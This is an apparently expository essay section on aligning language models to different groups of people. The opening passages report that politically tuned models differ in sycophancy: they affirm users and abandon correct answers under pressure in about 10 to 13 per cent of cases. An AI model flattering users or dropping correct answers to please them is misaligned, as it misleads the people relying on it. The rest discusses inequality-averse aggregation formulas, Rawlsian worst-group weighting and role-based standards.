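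The effect of tuning on sycophancy varied by group and by measure. Versions tuned to Democrats affirmed users more than the original models did, and versions tuned to Republicans affirmed them less. The two differed by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But the Democratic versions gave up correct answers under pressure less often, in about 10 per cent of cases compared with 13 per cent for the Republican versions. On four of the seven measures, the group a model was tuned to made no clear difference.

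Some of this may not be sycophancy. In one conflict, a man had left work for several hours because his grandmother was in hospital. The Democratic version's response supported him against his employer, while the Republican version's response supported workplace rules. Each response could reflect the values in that version's training data. A developer who used a single sycophancy score would average these changes together, and opposite changes would largely cancel.

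### Should the worst group count most?

Group-robust training assumes an answer to an ethical question that the experiments can't settle. Welfare economists write the options as a single formula, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used in an experiment at DeepMind:

$$W_\alpha = \left(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha} + \dots + u_n^{1-\alpha}}{n}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

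Here $u_1$ to $u_n$ are the utilities of the *n* people, and α, which was a group's weight earlier in this section, now measures aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, low utilities count for more, and in the limit only the lowest matters. (At α = 1 the formula becomes the geometric mean.)

Suppose one answer gives three equally large groups utilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another gives each group 0.6. The first answer has a higher average, 0.7 against 0.6, but a lower minimum. The formula ranks it higher until α reaches about 1.3, and ranks the second answer higher after that.

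Bakker and colleagues asked small groups of people in the UK for their opinions on political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. A language model wrote 16 candidate statements of common ground, a reward model predicted how much each person would agree with each one, and the formula then picked one. More than 65 per cent of the time, participants preferred the chosen statement to the best opinion written by a person. But the choice of α made no reliable difference to either the average or the lowest agreement. That choice matters only when the available responses force a trade-off between the two, and perhaps these didn't, because the candidates were too similar or because the one that was best on average was usually also the best for the least satisfied person.

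When they do, there is a good case for giving the worst group extra weight. In an average, tiny gains for many people can outweigh a large loss for a few, and those few may have no other system to use. The philosopher John Rawls argued for judging arrangements by how well the worst-off fare. A company that makes a promise to everyone also has a practical reason to look at the worst group, since it can't promise everyone a lower error than that group gets.

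Counting only the worst group is harder to defend. It would accept a loss of 0.20 for every other group to gain 0.01 for the worst one, even if that group contained only 1 per cent of users. Rawls had the basic institutions of a society in mind, and most chatbot requests matter much less. The result also depends on how the developer divides users into groups. If it divides them by party, low-income Catholics may never appear as a worst group. If the groups are small enough, one with a noisy estimate will always come last. A moderate α, applied to regret instead of raw reward, would protect groups from large losses without letting any single group decide the result.

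Any such rule also has to compare utilities between people, which Bakker and colleagues assume is possible. Reward scores have no natural zero, and answer shares don't measure how much people care, so a calculation of who is worst off can look more precise than it is.

### The case against aggregating preferences

A more basic objection is that alignment shouldn't consist of combining people's preferences, whatever the formula. A large worst-group error on a factual question may mean that the model is right. For example, if most members of a group believed that a safe vaccine was dangerous, a model that agreed with them would have a lower error for that group but give its members worse advice.

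People also want things from an AI system that don't depend on its sharing their views. The PRISM participants' most common request was truthfulness. Similarly, patients expect accurate information and respect from a doctor even if the doctor doesn't share their politics. On this view, developers should train AI systems to meet standards suited to their role, such as being accurate, representing disagreements fairly and leaving moral decisions to the user. Two people who want opposite laws on abortion could accept the same standards for how a chatbot discusses it. Developers would then ask whether each group considers its treatment fair, instead of how often the model picks the group's favourite answer.

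Standards don't remove the disagreement, though, because the people who write them have to decide what counts as fair and which experts to trust, and groups may differ on both. Developers still use human ratings to judge whether a response meets a standard, and a reward model trained on those ratings can fit some groups better than others. The objection is strongest for questions with a correct answer and weaker for choices of tone, emphasis or examples, where the only standard is often what people like.
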